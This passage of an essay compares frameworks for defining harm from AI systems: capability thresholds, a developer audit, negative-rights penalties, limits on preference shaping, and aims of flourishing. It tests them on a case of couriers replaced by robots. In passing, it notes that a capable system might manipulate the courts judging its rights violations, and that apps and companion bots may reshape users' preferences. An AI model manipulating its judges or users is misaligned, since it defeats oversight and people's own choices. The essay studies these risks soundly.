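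Some of these options are too poor to count as real freedom. London and Heidari therefore set a minimum for each basic capability on Nussbaum's list and define *Q*\* as the options that meet every minimum. The minimums allow for severe disability but don't vary with a person's wealth or society. London and Heidari give no figures for them.

An option has to meet all the minimums together. Suppose the mother has $1,000 a month left after losing her food benefit, and needs $700 for rent and $450 for food. An inspector who checked each need separately would find that she can afford either one, but she can't afford both, so her *Q*\* is empty.

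The model also includes what people value. It rates each option separately on each of the person's goals, such as career and family, and never adds the ratings up. An option is one of the person's best if no other option is better for one goal and at least as good for the rest. London and Heidari then give two necessary conditions for an interaction to be morally permissible:

1. If the person had at least one option that met every minimum, they still have one afterwards.
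2. For each of the person's best options beforehand, there is an option afterwards that is at least as good for every goal.

They also give two conditions for meaningful benefit, either of which is sufficient:

1. Every option that met the minimums still has an equal or better replacement in terms of basic capabilities, and at least one has a better replacement.
2. Each of the person's best options still has an equal or better replacement in terms of the person's own goals, and at least one has a better replacement.

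A voice-controlled speaker that lets someone play music without picking up a phone adds only a trivial option, and it usually meets neither condition.

The second necessary condition is very strict. Suppose the translator from the earlier example rates her options out of ten before AI changes her trade:

| Option | Career | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time translation | 8 | 4 |
| Part-time translation | 6 | 7 |
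| Teaching | 5 | 6 |

Her best options are full-time and part-time translation, since part-time translation beats teaching on both goals. Suppose a language model eliminates full-time translation but creates a job editing machine translations, which she rates 7 for career and 9 for family. Many people in her position would be pleased, but the change is impermissible because none of her remaining options gives her an 8 for career. The condition usefully prevents an official from deciding that more time with her family makes up for a worse career. It would also forbid a bakery from using AI to bake better bread if that ruined a rival baker's plans. London and Heidari leave open how to rank the interests of different people, and a regulator would need an answer before using this condition.

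The first necessary condition is much closer to a needs standard with thresholds. Its baseline is the person's options just before the interaction, which works for the mother because the software took away something she had. For people who are already below a minimum, London and Heidari say only that an interaction should not reduce their access to basic capabilities any further. A first-time applicant whom the software wrongly refuses is a borderline case, because the condition protects her only if the payment was already among her options. It seems to have been if the law entitled her to it.

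### When interference is unjustified

London and Heidari explain paternalism with an example from the philosopher Alan Goldman. Two friends are talking on a subway platform. One wants to go uptown but is so absorbed in the conversation that she steps onto a downtown train, and the other pulls her off. This is justified because four things are true:

- The friend knows what she would choose, given her considered values.
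- She is unaware of a relevant fact.
- There is no time to tell her.
- Pulling her off the train costs her less than going the wrong way would.

If any of these conditions is false, the interference is unjustified paternalism. Suppose a son installs a monitor in his elderly mother's home because he worries about her safety. If she understands the risk of a fall and still prefers her privacy, she isn't missing any facts, and he has acted on his own values instead of hers.

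This test is more exact than anything in the theories of need. It rarely justifies paternalism by a chatbot, because a chatbot is already talking to the person and can nearly always tell them what they don't know. The clearest exceptions are restrictions that people set up for themselves, such as software that stops them from sending messages when they are drunk.

London and Heidari mean their model to give ethicists and engineers a common vocabulary. They warn against programming a computer to check compliance with it, because they expect serious ethical and technical problems. Their own formulas show the danger. As written, the first condition for meaningful benefit requires an improvement on an option that already met every minimum, so someone too poor to have had such an option can't satisfy it. A program that applied the formula literally would conclude that a cash payment hadn't benefited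 any hungry family in this way, even if it lifted them above every minimum. A human reader can correct for this mistake, because London and Heidari clearly don't intend it. They describe lifting people above a minimum as the most significant kind of benefit.

### Auditing what developers assume about people

*A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) offers a less mathematical method that looks at conversion factors, the conditions that let someone turn a resource into a capability. A bicycle greatly expands what people can do in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, but not in a desert. Developers should therefore ask what they are assuming about the people their product is supposed to help.

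Their main example is an American algorithm that predicted patients' health risks. It rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients because it used health care spending as a proxy for illness. Spending is a reasonable proxy only among people who can get care. Suppose two people have the same heart disease, but one sees a specialist and spends $12,000 a year, while the other can't get to a clinic and spends $4,000. The algorithm would rate the second person as healthier.

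Ratti and Graves propose an internal audit in four steps:

1. The developers document how they built the system.
2. Software searches the document for places where the design relies on conversion factors.
3. Ethicists or social scientists in the company study these places and work out whom the system might exclude.
4. They discuss the results with the developers, who can then change the design.

In one hypothetical case, a company uses medical records to choose which people with diabetes get free meals. An auditor might notice that the scheme assumes everyone has a freezer and a microwave, which homeless patients lack. The developers might also have left out badly scanned records, which are hard to process and may come mostly from clinics in poorer areas.

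An audit like this could prevent harm before anyone goes without food or treatment, which makes it more useful to a developer than to a regulator. The audit depends on the company wanting to find problems, since the auditors work there and the method covers conduct beyond what the law requires. Ratti and Graves acknowledge that Nussbaum's threshold is unclear, so the audit has no clear measure of how serious a loss is.

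### Duties not to interfere

Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, want every civilian AI system to respect the negative rights that countries already broadly agree on, such as the rights to life and property and the right not to be tortured. A negative right protects a person from interference, while a positive right entitles them to something, such as a pension. Negative rights would limit how a system pursues its owner's goals. For example, they would forbid a household robot from keeping a house very clean by locking the family out, but would not specify what it should do instead.

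Duties not to interfere are easier to specify than duties to provide, partly because they can apply to everyone. Any system can have a duty not to poison people, but a duty to provide medicine has to fall on someone in particular. Bajgar and Horenovsky think the state is the natural choice, since it would be odd to make every AI system provide health care. Duties not to interfere also conflict less often. If two patients need the only free ambulance, dispatch software can't meet both needs, but it can avoid injuring either patient. Courts also have long experience of deciding whether someone has killed, injured or stolen.

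Bajgar and Horenovsky use that experience to define a violation. An action violates a right if a designated system of courts or commissions would judge that it does, and the AI system has to predict that judgment before it acts. If it is unsure, it should choose a safer plan or ask a human. They acknowledge that a capable system might learn to manipulate the judges.

Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest giving the system a penalty for violations that is large compared with the reward for its task. One of their formulas sets the penalty at *R*/*p*, where *R* is the largest reward the system can earn and *p* is a probability. If *R* is 100 and *p* is 1 percent, the penalty is 10,000. A plan with a 1 percent risk of a violation then has an expected penalty of 100, which cancels even the largest reward. A plan with a 0.5 percent risk has an expected penalty of 50, so the system would still go ahead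 if the task earned it 60. Bajgar and Horenovsky accept that this makes the rights less absolute than they sound, because almost every action carries some risk, but they would also block any plan whose risk was above a fixed limit.

This approach does little for people who lack something that nobody took from them. A system could respect every negative right while leaving a care-home resident without company or a child without a school. Bajgar and Horenovsky note that many positive rights have a negative side. For example, the right to health care implies that nobody should block a person's access to it. Bajgar and Horenovsky would apply this to AI systems where countries agree. The same reasoning could cover software that stops a food payment the law has already granted, but not a phone-data model like Togo's when it fails to find a poor family. They also concede that their proposal gives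 only limited protection against hard-to-predict effects on society, such as those of social media.

### Preferences and the systems that shape them

A standard based on preferences does not require a list. It would cover the novelist's manuscript, the congregation's hymns and the mother's anger at being called a fraud, none of which involves an unmet basic need. It also relies on people's own judgment of their lives, which they usually know best. And it suits how many developers already train language models, by asking people which of two answers they prefer and rewarding the model for answers like the preferred one.

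A familiar objection to using preferences as the standard is that people can prefer things that are bad for them. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) points out that users may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to understanding.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) raises the more basic problem that AI systems help create the preferences they then satisfy. People have several layers of preference, from momentary urges to lasting values. These change over time, partly because of the technology people use. Suppose a woman wants to watch videos for half an hour each evening. After six months with an app that plays the next video automatically, she wants to watch for two hours, and does. The app satisfies her new preference but takes up an hour and a half more of her evening than she originally wanted. Measuring her satisfaction can't show whether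 the app served her or changed her preferences to fit what it offers.

As evidence of such influence, Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing people's feeds shifted the emotions they expressed in their posts. In another experiment, before the 2018 American elections, people who gave up Facebook followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Both experiments show that platforms affect people, but an emotion in a post isn't a preference, and neither experiment shows that anyone's lasting values changed.

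Kanwal and Tran don't think AI systems can avoid influencing preferences, so they propose limits on how the systems do it. One limits conflict between a person's layers of preference, such as between an urge to keep watching and a commitment to get enough sleep. Another limits regret, so that a person looking back at the end doesn't think some readily available alternative would have been better.

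These two limits aren't enough, because the system has shaped the person who looks back. A companion app might gradually persuade a retired man that friends aren't worth the trouble. His urges and values would then agree, and he would regret nothing. Kanwal and Tran also call for limits on manipulation and for keeping people's beliefs accurate, which matter most in this case. A needs standard adds an outside check, because the app can change whether he wants company more easily than whether he needs it.

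That check isn't completely independent of technology either. Human and Watkins argue that AI can create new needs and new ways of meeting old ones. Often, though, people newly need only a satisfier, such as a phone for claiming benefits, and the underlying need for food or income hasn't changed.

Kanwal and Tran are more helpful on attribution. They separate what the AI system does from the structure of the interaction, which designers and institutions control. In the video example, the algorithm chose the videos, but a designer decided the next one should start automatically.

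### Aiming higher than avoiding harm

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that it isn't enough for AI to avoid harm. They say this sets a minimum standard but no higher goal. They draw a comparison with psychology, which spent most of the twentieth century on mental illness and then found that tools for diagnosing illness couldn't show what makes a life go well. A chatbot could likewise pass every safety test and still waste people's time or leave them less able to think for themselves. They would also test whether a chatbot helps people flourish, for instance by checking whether someone who completes a task with its help can later do it alone.

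They suggest that aiming at flourishing could prevent harms that a list of prohibitions misses, much as positive psychology can reduce psychiatric symptoms. The analogy is weak evidence about language models. They also see the danger of paternalism and want users and communities to choose their own goals, so someone who wants a system that simply follows instructions could have one.

This is a good case for building better products, but not for widening the definition of harm. If failing to help people flourish were a harm, a chatbot would harm a pupil by giving a competent but dull piano lesson. Laukkonen and colleagues concede that preventing harm has clearer criteria for success, and that people can agree on those criteria without agreeing on what flourishing is.

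### A lawful system that leaves people without income

The proposals answer the five questions very unevenly.

| Proposal | Losses that count | Size | Baseline | Attribution | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs-aware AI | Unmet needs of people, organisations or societies | Open | A desired or necessary level | Open | Open to debate |
| Five foundational values | Threats to any of the five | Open | Open | Includes indirect effects | Organisations that write specific rules |
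| Formal capability model | Basic capabilities and best life plans | Minimums without figures, or any loss to a best plan | Options before the interaction | Any change to resources, characteristics or society | The person, for life plans |
| Capability audit | Central capabilities | Unclear threshold | Open | Developers' assumptions and design choices | The company's auditors and developers |
| Negative rights | Violations of agreed rights | Severity scale and limit on risk | What the law permits | Courts or commissions | States agree the rights, and courts or commissions apply them |
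| Limits on preference change | Inner conflict, regret and manipulation | Limits without figures | A readily available alternative | Separates the AI's actions from the design | Mostly open |

The differences are easiest to see when nobody has broken a rule. Suppose a delivery company replaces 1,000 self-employed couriers with robots run by an AI system. The company gives the notice their contracts require, and the law grants self-employed people no unemployment benefit. Two months later, 600 of the couriers have found other work, 250 are living on savings or a partner's wages, and 150 can't afford enough food.

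A needs standard counts the 150 couriers as gravely harmed if they would have eaten properly had the company kept them on. That finding depends on the baseline, because they have lost nothing compared with what the law entitled them to. The legal baseline worked well for the mother's food payments, but here it would not count the couriers' hunger as a harm. Finding a grave harm also doesn't settle who should put it right, since the couriers would have had enough to eat if the company had kept them on or if the legislature had given them unemployment benefit.

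The first necessary condition in London and Heidari's model gives a slightly different count. Suppose ten of the 150 turned down warehouse jobs that would have met all their basic needs because they hoped for something better. They had an acceptable option, so they are no longer counted. But suppose 30 of the 250 are eating only because they have stopped paying rent, and have no option that provides both food and a home. Adding them brings the count to 170. The second necessary condition covers many more cases. A courier who used to train as a dancer every morning, and now works fixed shifts in a shop, may have lost her best option even though she earns more.

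The company violated none of the negative rights that Bajgar and Horenovsky propose, since it took nobody's property and stopped nobody from working elsewhere. It might have violated one if it had put the couriers on a secret blacklist. A positive right to income support would place a duty on the state, so using the robots wouldn't violate it.

The result of applying a preference standard depends on how preferences are combined. The 400 couriers without work have each lost $500 a week, or $200,000 in total. If 150,000 customers each save $2 a week, they gain $300,000, so by this measure the robots are an improvement. The case for London's ring roads had the same flaw, which is that small gains to many people can outweigh large losses to a few. Recording each person's frustrated preferences separately would avoid this, but it would list a hungry courier alongside a customer who misses chatting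 at the door. The company may also have partly shaped customers' preference for robots, if its app has shown robot delivery first for a year.

### Which combinations are coherent

Standards can be combined if they are used for different purposes. Rights can determine what a system may do, while needs measure how bad the result is. Bajgar and Horenovsky propose that rights violations should have different penalties, but they give only a few examples, such as a smaller penalty for a lost finger than for a death. A needs scale would provide a way to set the others. Wrongly stopping a family's food payments, for example, would carry a larger penalty if the family went hungry than if they had plenty of savings.

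This combination requires two precautions. Every violation has to carry some penalty, even if no need goes unmet. Otherwise discrimination like that in the Dutch benefits scandal would go unpunished when no parent lost money. The needs scale also has to apply where nobody violated a right, or the couriers' hunger would go unrecorded. In the couriers' case, a regulator might have no grounds to fine the delivery company, but could report 150 grave harms to the legislature, which could extend unemployment benefit to self-employed people.

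An assessment of harm can also use both needs and capabilities. An inspector can first find out who is going without food, which is easier to observe than freedom, and then ask whether they had a real alternative. The second question should apply only to adults who can decide for themselves, as in London and Heidari's model, because a small child who refuses to eat still has to be fed. A mean official could also use that question as an excuse, saying that a hungry man could have taken a job two hours away. The official should therefore have to show that the job would have met all his basic needs at once, including time to sleep and look after his children.

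Preferences can then decide between options that leave nobody below a threshold and violate nobody's rights. The higher aims that Laukkonen and colleagues describe also belong with preferences, as long as people choose them for themselves.

Other combinations contradict themselves. A regulator can't treat needs as a floor and also let customers' savings outweigh the couriers' hunger, because that trades needs off against other goods. Unmet needs also can't all be binding claims on every AI system, because dispatch software with one ambulance and two patients would then violate a claim whatever it did.

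A needs floor can also conflict with London and Heidari's protection of life plans. Suppose the legislature pays for the couriers' benefit with a tax that prevents a rich collector from buying the last painting he wants. The floor requires the benefit, but the second necessary condition, read literally, forbids the tax that funds it. London and Heidari protect life plans only if they don't impinge on other people's basic entitlements, so feeding the couriers first would fit their view.
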